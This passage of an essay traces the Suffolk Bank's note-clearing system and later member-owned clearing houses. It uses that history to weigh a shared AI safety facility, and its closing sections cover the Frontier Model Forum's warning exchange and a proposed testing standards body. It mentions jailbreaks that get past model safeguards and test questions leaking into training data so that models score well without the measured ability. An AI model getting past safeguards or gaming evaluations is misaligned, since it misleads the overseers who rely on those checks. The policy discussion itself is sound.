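| New York (free banks only) | 1838–1863 | 449 | 160 | 34 | 8% |

The table is a rough guide, because nobody has traced the payments of a few closed banks in Massachusetts, Maryland and New York, and because it includes decades before the Suffolk existed. But Maine did more than twice as badly as Massachusetts, although both belonged to the system for more than thirty years. New York's free banks, which had no such system, came close to the Massachusetts record.

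Rolnick and colleagues also estimate how much a randomly chosen dollar of notes was worth at different dates. They average what each bank eventually paid per dollar of its notes, weighting each bank by the value of its notes in circulation on that date. For Massachusetts, the average was 96.7 cents in 1825, 94.7 cents in 1830 and 94 cents in 1835, so after ten years of clearing at par, the state's notes were slightly riskier than when the Suffolk began. The figure then rose to 99.6 cents in 1840 and a full dollar in 1845, after the panic of 1837 and the years that followed had closed many of the weaker banks.

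Few people can have lost six cents on the dollar in practice, because most spent a note long before its bank failed. Those still holding notes when a Massachusetts bank closed and paid below par lost 56 cents on the dollar on average, and in Maine they lost 70. The numbers for 1835 suggest that the Suffolk made notes easy to spend some time before it made them safe, if the Suffolk was what made them safe. In New York, where the law required bonds as security, the value of free-bank notes never fell below 99 cents in the same calculation, but the notes still sold at a discount away from where they were issued.

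Weber (2012), in *Clearing Arrangements in the United States before the Federal Reserve System*, compares the Suffolk system with clearing houses, the member-owned associations that many cities set up from 1853. He finds fewer failures under the Suffolk system and attributes the difference to incentives, arguing that the Suffolk had reason to watch its debtors because it alone bore the losses on its loans. The explanation is plausible, and the Suffolk's letters to country bankers support it, but the letters do not show how many of those bankers would have failed without the advice.

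### Boston compared with New York

*The Efficiency of Self-Regulated Payments Systems*, by Calomiris and Kahn, is the most ambitious attempt to judge the system as a whole. They set out to test whether it was efficient or mainly let Boston's banks exploit the others.

Calomiris and Kahn compared banks in New England, which had a private clearing system, with banks in the neighbouring Mid-Atlantic states, which did not. The comparison was possible because regulations in New York City, the obvious centre for a similar Mid-Atlantic system, limited the scope for building one. If the Suffolk system mainly served to exploit country banks, those banks should have issued fewer notes or kept more coin idle, and Boston's banks should have been unusually profitable.

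They found instead that New England's banks could issue more notes, which traded at low and uniform discounts. Banks on the edges of the region issued notes freely and managed with little coin. Boston's banks did not earn high profits, and investors did not value their shares unusually highly relative to their book capital.

Calomiris and Kahn also used share prices to measure risk. When a bank's loans go bad, its shareholders lose money first, and its noteholders and depositors lose only once the shareholders' capital is gone. The more the share price varies and the thinner that capital is, the more likely losses are to reach noteholders. Calomiris and Kahn combined balance sheets with the returns on bank shares and concluded that investors considered lending by Boston's banks less risky for noteholders and depositors than lending by New York's.

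This is better evidence than a count of failures because it does not rely on a few dozen events, but it still compares two regions that differed in other ways. In their 1997 paper, Rolnick and colleagues doubt that New York's regulations were restrictive enough to explain why nobody built a similar system there. They also ask why Philadelphia's banks did not try to build one. If the regulations were not the obstacle, something else about New England made the system possible, and that might also have made the region's banks safer.

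### Thin reserves

Calomiris and Kahn count low specie reserves among the system's benefits, since members could operate with less idle coin. Whitney, writing in 1878, saw low reserves as a danger. Coin had fallen below 7.5 per cent of notes and deposits in 1836, and he counts this shortage among the signs of the crash that came the next year.

The same thing happened again in the 1850s. Between 1852 and 1857, the number of New England banks grew from 361 to 504 and their loans from $148 million to $192 million. By 1857 coin had fallen below nine per cent of notes and deposits. On 14 October of that year, the Suffolk suspended specie payments along with the other banks, for the second time in twenty years. Its directors recorded their view that Boston could have kept paying "but for the unfortunate action in New York". Perhaps it could have, but the banks held too little coin to risk trying.

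The Suffolk made banks redeem their notes, which is not the same as making them keep adequate reserves. A bank could redeem its notes with a balance in Boston, a bundle of other banks' notes or an overdraft. These were good substitutes for coin while most banks were sound and only a few were short. They were much less useful when everybody wanted coin at once, because the balances in Boston were only a claim on the Suffolk. By late 1836, overdrafts had reduced the Suffolk's own coin so far that its directors thought it best to stop issuing its notes. The Suffolk also presented only notes for payment, so it had no way to make a country bank provide for its local depositors, who had a claim on the same coin.

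Developers who wanted access to a shared AI facility would have a similar reason to prepare for whatever it tested and put less effort into everything else. The Suffolk at least required banks to do something noteholders cared about directly, whereas a safety test would usually be a stand-in for how a model behaves in use, which is what people care about.

### The Panic of 1837

The suspension of May 1837 took away the Suffolk's power to demand coin. Many banks stayed anyway, which is good evidence that they wanted the system. The banks of Vermont resolved to support it. Merchants who traded with Maine asked the Suffolk to keep accepting a Bangor bank's notes until they could visit or write to that bank.

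The Suffolk was in good condition, having spent the second half of 1836 calling in loans. Seventeen days after the suspension, Stone told a correspondent in Augusta, Maine, that his bank was ready to pay coin again that day and would stay ready until the others were. In April 1838 the Suffolk told all its correspondents to settle their accounts by 1 July, and coin payments for notes of $5 and under began at once. Confidence returned quickly. In the first week no Boston bank had to pay out more than $500 in coin on any day, and at many, customers brought in more coin than they took out.

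Rolnick, Weber and Smith, in *The Suffolk Bank and the Panic of 1837*, argue that the Suffolk did some of what a central bank does today, lending reserves to other banks and keeping payments moving. They find that New England's banks came through the panic better than banks elsewhere. The region also suffered less in the slump that followed, which lasted almost five years nationally. An earlier version of the paper calls the Suffolk "one reason" for this, which seems about right, because New England's mills and merchants might have done better than cotton planters and canal builders under any banking system.

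The Suffolk helped Rhode Island's banks by allowing them a very large overdraft, but it cut off many banks in Maine. Whitney gives no total for the losses in Maine but calls them "very great" and says they badly damaged the directors' confidence in banks there.

Weber's later comparison is less favorable about the Suffolk's role in a crisis. He finds that it acted less like a lender of last resort (one that lends to sound banks when nobody else will) than the clearing houses did. Events in October 1857 support this finding. A committee of bankers from Springfield, Massachusetts, afraid that the Suffolk was about to stop taking some of their notes, asked it to support the town's banks. The directors replied that they had no plans to cut off any particular bank, but could not promise "to sustain any one bank or class of banks" and would judge each case individually. This was prudent for a private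 company that would have borne any loss alone.

### The Suffolk's profits

The Suffolk paid its shareholders ordinary returns until about 1833, then became the most profitable bank in Boston. Rolnick and colleagues compared its half-yearly dividends, as a percentage of its capital, with the averages for other Massachusetts banks.

| | Suffolk | Seven other Boston banks | Massachusetts banks outside Boston |
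|---|---|---|---|
| June 1825 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.11 |
| June 1830 | 3.00 | 2.58 | 2.91 |
| September 1835 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.11 |
| October 1840 | 4.00 | 3.15 | 2.93 |
| November 1845 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 3.23 |
| September 1850 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.01 |
| August 1855 | 5.00 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| October 1859 | 4.00 | 3.86 | 3.74 |

Rolnick and colleagues (1998) report that from 1834 to 1858 the Suffolk's annual dividends were about two percentage points above those of a typical bank. In every year of that period except 1839 and 1840, the Suffolk's lowest share price was higher than the highest share price of any other Boston bank.

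This finding and that of Calomiris and Kahn, who found no sign of unusual profits in Boston, can both be correct if the Suffolk made a great deal from clearing notes and its neighbours made very little. Calomiris and Kahn looked at Boston's banks in general, and one very profitable bank hardly changes an average. In August 1855, the Suffolk paid 5 per cent and the seven others averaged 3.93 per cent. The average for all eight was 4.06 per cent, only slightly more than country banks were paying.

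Calomiris and Kahn take the ordinary profits of Boston's banks as evidence that nobody was exploiting control of the payments system. That would follow if Boston's banks had controlled it together, but the Suffolk ran the business alone for most of its life, so its own dividends are the better guide. They support the conclusion of *The Suffolk Banking System reconsidered* that the bank served its shareholders "quite successfully". The other Boston banks could hold deposits for country banks and redeem notes on their behalf, yet they gained little from this, which Rolnick and colleagues (1997) call something of a mystery.

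The Suffolk's regular dividends also understate what it earned. In September 1839, it paid its shareholders an extra $250,000, a third of its capital, which they could use to buy new shares. By 1852 it had built up another surplus, of $330,000. That March, its book-keeper and receiving teller disappeared after taking more than $214,000 to cover their stock market losses. The bank recovered less than $9,000 at the time, charged the rest to its surplus, and still paid its usual 5 per cent dividend in April.

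Rolnick and colleagues argue that the high dividends were not a reward for risk, even though the Suffolk had more money at stake in other banks than its entire capital. Their reason is that its profits were high every year, whereas a bank that earns more by taking risks ought to have some bad years. The panic should have produced one, yet the Suffolk paid its shareholders 9 per cent a year in 1837 and 1838, while it was writing off its Maine debts.

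### Where the money came from

Two percentage points on a capital of $1 million is $20,000 a year. The permanent deposits could have supplied all of it. If three hundred banks had each left the minimum of $2,000, free of interest, in 1847, and the Suffolk had lent the money at six per cent, it would have earned $36,000. Subtracting the redemption department's budget of $14,000 for that year leaves $22,000. This estimate is rough, because some banks kept their accounts elsewhere in Boston and others left more than the minimum. It also ignores interest earned on overdrafts and losses from failures.

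Spread over three hundred banks, the extra profit was less than $70 per bank per year. The country banks' complaint looks stronger if one compares what they gave up with the cost of the clerical work. The small bank described in the *Merchants' Magazine* in 1841 lost $180 a year in interest on its permanent deposit and had about $120,000 of its notes redeemed, which works out to $1.50 per $1,000. The Suffolk was then spending about eight cents per $1,000 on its redemption department. The gap was wide, though it also had to cover the cost of getting coin out of distant banks and the notes of any that failed.

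The Suffolk's other source of profit was lending to other banks. From 1828 to 1854, it held 30 to 50 per cent of the money that Massachusetts banks held on deposit for other banks. In 1831 its loans to other banks were about as large as those of several competitors, but in 1833 they were three times as large as any other bank's, and its dividends began to rise. Rolnick and colleagues think that clearing notes and lending helped each other, because a bank that cleared everyone's notes could see which banks were short of money and was well placed to lend to them.

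They also suggest that clearing notes was a natural monopoly, a business that one company can run more cheaply than two. One clearer is cheaper because debts between banks cancel only if they are brought together in the same place. If three hundred banks were divided equally between two clearers, about half of all pairs of banks would be on opposite sides. The clearers would have to exchange those banks' notes and settle with each other, which would take more sorting and probably more coin. According to Financial History, the Suffolk had no competitors in New England, while New York and Philadelphia had several.

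A monopoly of this kind is not necessarily wasteful. The permanent deposit worked as a fixed charge for belonging, while the additional balance rose with a bank's use of the service. A company that can adjust a fixed charge to the size of the customer may serve everyone worth serving and keep most of the benefit for itself. Rolnick and colleagues believe this is roughly what happened. Randall Kroszner, an economist who commented on their article in the same journal, questioned whether the Suffolk's history can settle the matter, but thought they had found something important in the link between clearing and lending.

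The states gave the monopoly some help. In 1842, Vermont gave member banks a substantial tax advantage. A year later, Massachusetts prohibited banks from paying out one another's notes, so a bank that took in a competitor's note had to get it redeemed. These laws made it harder to leave the system, but they cannot explain how it grew, because most of New England's banks had already joined by then.

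### What the other banks got

The Boston banks had hoped in 1824 to replace country notes with their own, but they did not succeed. Rolnick and colleagues cite an estimate that country notes made up more than half of those circulating in Boston between 1812 and 1844. Par clearing may even have helped country notes by removing any reason to refuse them. The Boston banks did get a convenient service at a falling price. The permanent deposit the Suffolk required from each of them fell from an initial $30,000 to $5,000 by 1835. A country bank left $2,000 for every $100,000 of its capital. At that rate, an average Boston bank, with about $920,000 of capital in 1824, would have had to leave more than $18,000.

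The country banks' circulation generally did not fall, although they had expected it to. Between 1825 and 1855, the notes issued by all Massachusetts banks rose from $4.1 million to $22.9 million, and the average bank's outstanding notes rose from $85,000 to $137,000. Much of that increase reflects a growing economy. But a note that shops from Connecticut to Maine accepted at face value was also a better product than one they took at a discount, and the issuing bank still earned most of the interest on it.

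## Why the system ended, and how member-owned clearing houses differed

Country banks did well under the Suffolk system, yet about half the banks in New England left it once they had an alternative. In 1858 a competitor opened in Boston with country banks among its shareholders, and before the end of that year the Suffolk gave up its regular clearing business. By then, banks in New York and Boston had also set up clearing houses owned by their members. A facility run by AI developers would be more like these clearing houses than like the Suffolk, because the companies following its rules would also make them.

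### Isolated resistance, and help from the states

For thirty years the Suffolk's opponents could inconvenience it but had no alternative to replace it. The bank in South Royalston that had the Suffolk's messenger arrested eventually accepted the usual terms. The Veazie Bank of Bangor did better, because Maine's law on delayed payment let it keep the Suffolk waiting and then pay with coin drawn from the Suffolk. But the Suffolk lost only some time and interest, and other banks still had no new way to redeem their notes.

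State law probably helped the Suffolk more than it hindered it. According to *The End of the Suffolk System*, Vermont in 1842 exempted banks that redeemed their notes at par in Boston from a one per cent tax on capital. A bank with $100,000 of capital would have saved $1,000 a year, while the writer in the *Merchants' Magazine* put the whole cost of the Suffolk's system for a bank of that size at $600. On these figures, the exemption more than covered the cost of membership. The Massachusetts law of 1843 against paying out other banks' notes also brought work to the Suffolk.

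Maine helped both sides, passing the law that the Veazie Bank used but favouring the Suffolk by name in its statutes of 1857. In the section limiting how many notes a bank could issue, the legislature let banks count as specie up to $3,000 of coin deposited at the Suffolk. It also treated notes redeemed in Boston as no longer in circulation. A Maine bank could therefore keep some of its coin in Boston without reducing its lending at home.

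### The circular of March 1853

The dispute that did the Suffolk lasting harm was with another Boston bank. Some country banks kept no account with the Suffolk and used a different Boston bank as their agent, which held their money and paid for their notes. The Suffolk accepted these notes at par like any others and sent them to the agent the next day, so it held them for one day without security.

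Suppose a Connecticut bank failed overnight, with $8,000 of its notes at the Suffolk and $10,000 of its money at its Boston agent. The Suffolk had already credited its customers with the $8,000. If the agent refused the notes in the morning, the Suffolk would be left with a claim on a failed bank, while the agent would still have the money meant to pay for the notes.

Something like this happened early in 1853. Two Connecticut banks, the Eastern Bank of West Killingly and the Woodbury Bank, got into trouble, and their agent refused to take their notes from the Suffolk. On 21 March the Suffolk notified every Boston bank that acted as an agent, by circular, that it would now accept their clients' notes only "for account and at the risk of such Boston banks", until an agent gave notice that it would stop redeeming them. If an agent did not want to answer for a particular client, it had to say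 so, and the Suffolk would then refuse that client's notes or make a different arrangement with it.

Whitney reports that few of the agents replied and that the Suffolk took their silence as consent. The Exchange Bank, which acted for about twenty country banks, protested and refused to be bound. Under its new rule, the Suffolk had to reject the notes of all twenty. It first wrote to each of them to explain the situation. The country banks were angry with the Exchange Bank, whose refusal suggested that it doubted their credit, and at least ten moved their accounts to the Suffolk.

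The rule was reasonable, since the agent held the client's money and was better placed to notice trouble. But the Suffolk had imposed it on its competitors by letter, and had then taken half the customers of the one that objected. Some country banks were already trying to set up a rival clearing bank, but had found no support in Boston until the Exchange Bank joined them.

### The Bank of Mutual Redemption

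Massachusetts chartered the rival, the Bank of Mutual Redemption, in May 1855. The state's *Bank Commissioners' Report* gives its authorised capital as $3 million, three times the Suffolk's. According to Whitney, many country banks supported it because they had come to believe that redeeming notes was very profitable and wanted a share of the profit as stockholders. He says weaker banks supported it because they resented the limits on their circulation and hoped for easier terms.

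The new bank took three years to open. Meanwhile, the Suffolk had so many notes to sort that in December 1855 its directors seriously discussed giving up the business or dividing it between two banks. They decided to carry on and asked the legislature for permission to invest more in their building. The Senate agreed, but the House refused. The directors instead leased their spare land to an insurance company, which put up a building and rented it to the bank.

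When the Bank of Mutual Redemption opened in 1858, the members of the Boston clearing house, including the Suffolk, refused to admit it. Many of the country banks that backed it withdrew their permanent deposits from the Suffolk and asked the Suffolk to send their notes to the new bank for payment. The Suffolk declined, arguing that the other Boston banks paid for its services with a permanent deposit and that the new bank, which had not left one, should not get the same service free.

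The Suffolk and the new bank each now held notes that the other was supposed to redeem. A country bank that had left the Suffolk was afraid the Suffolk would return its notes and demand coin. If it had no account with the new bank either, it feared the same from both.

The Suffolk gave way first. Whitney writes that it stopped the regular counting and sorting of country notes on 1 November 1858. Osborne's *Suffolk Bank announces its intention to end the Suffolk Banking System*, citing an almanac published the following year, gives 30 November as the announced closing date of the "foreign money" desk. Whitney had the bank's own records and is probably more reliable. Both dates could be right if the Suffolk ended its old terms at the start of the month and kept the desk open until the end.

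The Suffolk still offered to take country notes from Boston banks for a fee of 25 cents per $1,000, and many accepted. It also continued to take them from country banks that kept a satisfactory account. In March 1859 the two clearing banks agreed to accept from each other the notes their customers sent in. The agreement lasted a year, until they disagreed over when a Rhode Island bank should stop being responsible for its redeemed notes.

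State legislatures were meanwhile adapting to the change. Six days after the agreement of 1859, the Massachusetts legislature passed *An Act to Amend an Act to Incorporate the Bank of Mutual Redemption*, which altered only the new bank's charter. The Maine legislature deleted the words that had favoured coin deposited at the Suffolk. The *Public Laws of the State of Maine* for 1859 also allowed the state's banks to buy shares in the Bank of Mutual Redemption. The bill for this measure limited each bank to five per cent of its own capital and $10,000.

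The Suffolk closed what was left of its redemption department in 1866 because the department cost much more than it earned. Gorton and Tallman (2016), in *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?*, explain that a prohibitive federal tax had by then driven the notes of state-chartered banks out of use. National bank notes backed by government bonds replaced them. The Bank of Mutual Redemption therefore had only a few years to show whether a clearing bank owned by its customers would be as strict with them as the Suffolk had been.

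### Two explanations of the collapse

When the Suffolk's directors gave up the business, they wrote that for many years the bank had had "no motive beyond that of securing to the community" the benefits of the system, and that the work and risk had cost as much as the deposits earned. They said the bank's enemies were now using its demands for coin to turn the public against it. Dropping those demands, they argued, would make the system useless, so the bank would withdraw and let others try a system run on "less stringent principles".

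The claim about motives is hard to believe, because the Suffolk paid its shareholders 10 per cent every year from 1847 to 1858. Its dividend fell to 9 per cent in 1859 and stayed there for three years, so the lost business had probably been profitable. The directors may have been right that the business no longer paid by the autumn of 1858, but many of the deposits had gone by then, so the lack of profit was a result of the banks' leaving and not a reason for it.

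They were more convincing about the demands for coin. If a bank demands coin for the notes of a customer that has just moved to a competitor, people will call it revenge, even though the bank is owed the money just as it would be by an overdrawn customer.

The economic historian Howard Bodenhorn blames the system's end on the Suffolk's prices. In *Making the Little Guy Pay* (2002), he argues that large Boston banks pressed the Suffolk to shift the system's costs to small country banks, which then subsidised the large ones. A competitor that priced its services efficiently later drove the Suffolk from the market.

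A rough calculation supports him. Suppose forty Boston banks sent in half of the $400 million of notes the Suffolk redeemed in 1857, or $5 million each. At ten cents per $1,000, the clerks' work on each bank's notes cost $500. If a Boston bank's permanent deposit was still $5,000, as in 1835, the bank gave up only $300 a year in interest. The same work would have cost the bank $1,250 at the fee the Suffolk charged after it closed its regular business. The small country bank of 1841, by contrast, gave up $180 a year, while sorting its notes cost about $10.

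Whether this was unfair depends partly on who ought to pay for sorting a note. The Suffolk could have argued that the issuing bank had earned interest on the note, while a Boston bank sending it in was only returning it. Financial History suggests that price discrimination, or charging customers different prices, might justify the Suffolk's terms. But charging some customers far more than it costs to serve them is risky, because a competitor can undercut that price and still make a profit.

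Bodenhorn's explanation also accounts better for the number of banks that left. If banks had mainly wanted to escape discipline, only the weak ones should have left, but half the banks in New England did, and so many can hardly have been weak. His argument does leave a practical problem, because a new clearing bank with ten customers has few debts to cancel and is of little use to them. Shared ownership probably helped to solve this, since banks that had invested in the new company had a reason to move their accounts when it opened, and each knew that the others did too.

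A shared AI facility could lose its users in a similar way. If smaller developers felt they were paying for a service that mostly benefited the largest ones, they might set up their own facility, where they could choose easier safety tests.

### How banks governed a clearing house

New York's banks set up the first American clearing house because their old way of settling debts was slow and easy to abuse. Each bank sent a porter round the others every day with the cheques it had taken in, but the banks paid what they owed only on Fridays. Some speculative banks used the delay to lend out money they owed. Such a bank would owe $2,000 or $3,000 to each of thirty others, perhaps $100,000 in all. It borrowed enough on Thursday to pay on Friday, and by Saturday it owed the others money again.

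From 11 October 1853, fifty-two banks met every day in one room to exchange their claims. Each then paid or received only the difference between the total it owed the others and the total they owed it. On the first day they exchanged claims of $22.6 million and settled them with $1.3 million. Boston's banks copied the arrangement in 1856. *The (Dis)Advantages of Clearinghouses Before the Fed* (Jaremski, 2017) describes clearing houses as non-profit organisations that charged their members only enough to cover administrative costs.

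A member that failed between the exchange and the payment could leave the others with a large loss. Gorton and Tallman attribute clearing houses' supervision of their members to this risk. In New York, a committee examined each bank that applied to join, and three quarters of the members at a meeting then had to vote to admit it. Only five small banks stayed out at the start. When two or three of them applied later, the members turned them down because they judged that these banks could not meet the requirements. The founders had paid no admission fee, but by 1909 a new member paid at least $5,000 and needed capital and surplus of at least $500,000.

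The committee could also examine existing members and require them to put up securities. Gorton and Tallman quote a 1912 description of how the clearing houses of Chicago and St. Louis examined their members. The examiner arrived without warning, and the bank had to show him whatever books and papers he asked for. He counted the cash and looked for bad debts, loans to the bank's own directors and bonds valued above their market price. If the bank ignored his recommendations, the clearing house could suspend or expel it.

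The Suffolk had never had such a right. The clearing houses' examiners had an advantage over the government's. A firm might borrow from several banks at once, taking an amount from each that looked safe on its own. A clearing-house examiner knew about the borrower's dealings with the other banks and could see when the total was too large.

Members of New York's clearing house could expel a bank by a majority vote of the whole association, and two committees acting together could suspend one in an emergency until the members met. By the end of February 1856, the members had already expelled four banks. A bank that lost its membership could in principle find a member to clear its cheques, but the public would want to know why it had left. Gorton and Tallman quote a writer who thought in 1903 that withdrawing from a clearing house to avoid its orders was much the same as closing down.

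The New York members also adopted a rule very similar to the one in the Suffolk's circular. A member that cleared cheques for an outside bank was liable for them as if they were its own. This liability lasted until the exchanges on the morning after the member gave notice that it was stopping. The banks that would bear the liability had voted for the rule, whereas the Exchange Bank had objected to a similar rule when a competitor imposed it.

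Members could use the same powers to protect their profits. From 1899 the New York clearing house set minimum charges for collecting most out-of-town cheques, at a tenth of one per cent for the nearer states and a quarter of one per cent for the rest. A bank that charged its customers less, or secretly gave some of the money back, had to pay the association $5,000, and the members could expel it for a second offence. These rules did not make any bank safer. Developers who gave a shared facility the power to fine or exclude its members would have to make sure that power was used only for safety.

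### What the public was allowed to know

Clearing houses kept the results of their examinations secret. In November 1881, after rumours about the Tradesmen's National Bank of New York, a committee examined it and told the newspapers that it was "entirely sound and its capital unimpaired". Gorton and Tallman quote the committee's minutes from five days later, which record a private warning to the bank's officers about weak assets, speculative investments and the large loans they had made to themselves. The committee told them that disaster must eventually follow unless they reformed the bank at once.

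There is a case for this kind of secrecy in banking, because depositors who hear that a bank is in difficulty will rush to withdraw their money, which can ruin a bank that would otherwise have recovered. The case is much weaker for a dangerous AI model, since hiding a bad test result does not make the model safer. Developers who owned a shared facility would still be tempted to hide bad results, because bad publicity for one member could hurt the others.

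New York's clearing house normally made its members publish figures for their loans, deposits and cash every week. During a panic, it stopped publishing figures for individual banks, as it did from 22 September to 8 December 1873. The members feared that depositors would otherwise identify the weakest bank, withdraw their money until it failed, and then do the same to the next.

### Lending in a panic

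The clearing houses' main remedy for a panic was the loan certificate. Suppose a member bank was short of cash but held $100,000 in good promissory notes from merchants. It could pledge these to the clearing house and receive certificates for up to $75,000. It used the certificates instead of cash to pay what it owed other members at the daily exchange, which left it with more cash for its depositors. The bank paid interest of about six per cent until it redeemed the certificates. If it failed and the pledged notes did not cover the debt, the surviving members shared the loss.

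In the panic of 1907, New York's banks took out $101 million of clearing house loan certificates, backed by about $152 million in pledged notes and securities. The next year, the president of the clearing house said it had issued $260 million of the certificates on nine occasions without losing a dollar.

The support came with obligations. When the Chemical National Bank refused to accept other banks' certificates, the New York clearing house suspended it for three months. In October 1907, a committee examined the Mercantile National Bank, announced at midnight that it was solvent, and arranged for nine banks to lend it $200,000 each on the condition that all its directors resign, including some the committee thought well qualified. The Suffolk had lectured country bankers on their loans, but it could not have replaced a bank's whole board.

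The two kinds of institution briefly operated side by side in Boston. In October 1857, the Suffolk told Springfield's bankers that it could not promise to support them. That same month, the members of the Boston clearing house agreed to accept one another's notes in settlement, up to five per cent of each bank's capital, and to share any losses. The Suffolk's limit was ten per cent, because it was redeeming notes for most of New England. When the city's merchants asked for more lending, the members doubled the limits. This helped Boston's banks, but the clearing house had no more duty to Springfield than the Suffolk did.

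Weber attributes the Suffolk system's fewer failures and the clearing houses' readier emergency lending to different incentives, which could have come from how losses were shared. A loss of $1 million would have wiped out the Suffolk's capital. If fifty clearing-house members of equal size had shared that loss, each would have lost $20,000. Members could therefore lend more freely in a crisis, but each also had less reason to monitor the others beforehand.

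Most clearing houses came later than the Suffolk system and dealt mainly in cheques, so some of the difference in failures in Weber's comparison may be due to the period or the type of debt.

### The banks outside

Clearing houses normally lent only to their members, and many banks never joined. Jaremski studied the yearly accounts of 7,202 banks in seven states, from New York to Minnesota, between 1880 and 1910. About a thousand of these banks were in cities that had a clearing house by 1910, and 56 per cent of that group joined.

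| Banks in cities with a clearing house | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Closed between 1880 and 1910 | 35% | 55% |
| Estimated effect of a clearing house on the chance of closing in a given year | 1 percentage point lower | 3.2 percentage points higher |

The second row allows for differences in the banks' accounts, the growth of their cities and other local conditions. It suggests that a clearing house made non-member banks in its city more likely to close than they were before it opened.

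Jaremski thinks this was because non-members took more risks with their cash. Once their city had a clearing house, they moved an extra 1.4 per cent of their assets into deposits at other banks, which paid interest. They may have assumed that the clearing house would protect the whole city in a panic. When a panic came, the banks holding their money stopped paying it out, and the clearing house lent only to its members. Depositors also knew which banks it protected and were more likely to run on the others.

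If stronger banks were more likely to join, membership would look more useful than it was. Jaremski checked and found that a bank's earlier riskiness did not predict whether it joined. But he studied banks already operating when a clearing house opened, and an established association could be more selective, as New York's was. His count of closures may also include a few banks that merged or changed their names.

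New York's trust companies did much the same business as banks, but state law did not require them to keep any cash in reserve. The clearing house's members, who kept about 25 per cent of their deposits in cash, were losing business to them. In 1903 the clearing house ordered trust companies that cleared through a member to hold five per cent in cash, rising to at least ten per cent the following year. Its members had good reason to worry about safety, but they also stood to gain if their competitors' costs rose. Almost all the trust companies gave up their access to the clearing house and continued to operate without it.

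Four years later, depositors rushed to withdraw their money from the trust companies, including many that proved solvent when examined. The clearing house would not help, and the banker J. P. Morgan had to organise a rescue with money from the Treasury and private lenders. Afterwards, New York State required trust companies to keep a cash reserve of 15 per cent. The clearing house had been right about the danger, but access to its services had not been valuable enough for the trust companies to accept its rule.

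Jaremski argues that this exclusiveness was one reason Congress created the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in 1913 instead of building on the clearing houses. The law required every national bank to join but let state banks choose, and in 1929 only about 35 per cent of the country's state and national banks were members.

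## What a shared AI facility could withhold

New York's trust companies gave up their access to the clearing house because it was worth less to them than the cash they would have had to hold. Frontier developers would judge a shared facility the same way. Four services might give the facility some leverage over them: an exchange of warnings, a joint testing site, a pool of computing power, and a scheme by which shops and payment companies recognise members' AI agents. In late 2026, developers seem to run only the exchange of warnings together, and one leading American company does not take part.

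### Warnings about threats and incidents

The Frontier Model Forum runs the exchange under an agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members tell one another about weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and tampered training data. They also share signs that somebody is trying to break into a model, and information about abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon. Sharing is voluntary, and only member firms take part.

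By February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The update doesn't give the number of warnings or an example of a harm they prevented, so it is hard to judge how useful the service is.

In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a better model's answers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, that its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

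Incident reports are a separate matter. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term for reports that a company sends to an authority after something goes wrong, usually by a deadline. Developers do not seem to have a joint service for these reports.

The Forum still has only six members. Just Security notes that they include neither SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor any start-up. Chinese developers do not belong either, although some might be advanced enough to join. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least a year, and the best Chinese models are only months behind.

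The Forum already makes access depend on safety, at least in its written conditions. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* required a company to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks. It also required the company to show that it reviewed the safety of its models, that a review could delay or suspend a release, and that it supported outside evaluations. These conditions concern a company's procedures. They include no test that a model must pass and no stated consequence for a member that stops following its own guidelines.

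Suppose a member discovers a prompt that gets several companies' models to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The other members can block it within a day. An outsider might not find out for weeks, until its own staff notice or the method appears online. The delay would put the public at serious risk but probably do little harm to the outsider's business, since few customers would hear about it. The outsider can also hire its own testers, read what the members publish and talk to the government. SpaceXAI is outside the Forum, which suggests that a developer can compete without the shared warnings, though it is unclear whether SpaceXAI ever applied to join.

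### A joint testing site

At a joint testing site, developers would run unreleased models on secure computers, and testers would use unpublished questions. A good question about weapons may be dangerous to publish. Published questions also tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Even without this problem, tests become less useful as models improve. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that many public tests of hacking ability were close to useless because so many models did well on them. Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in one widely used set.

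Governments run the closest thing to such a site. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models, and Britain's AI Security Institute has built simulated computer networks for models to attack. The developers have no site of their own, but the Forum's members have used their exchange to develop test questions on biological and cyber risks.

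The talks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held in 2026 might lead to a joint site. In July, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body that would test models for dangerous abilities and deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The leading companies would fund the body, and Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted independent experts and people from the open-source community on its board.

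OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it had been talking to Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But within days plaintiffs had sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow down, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported a plan to launch a body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. There seems to have been no news of a launch by early December.

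The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that its enforcement powers had not been set out. 李's Chinese summary of the plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the working group was still discussing whether the Authority should test models itself. Some in the group doubted that CAISI had the resources to do all the testing frontier models would need. Membership was also undecided. Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, and some in the industry feared that the Authority would become a barrier to new competitors.

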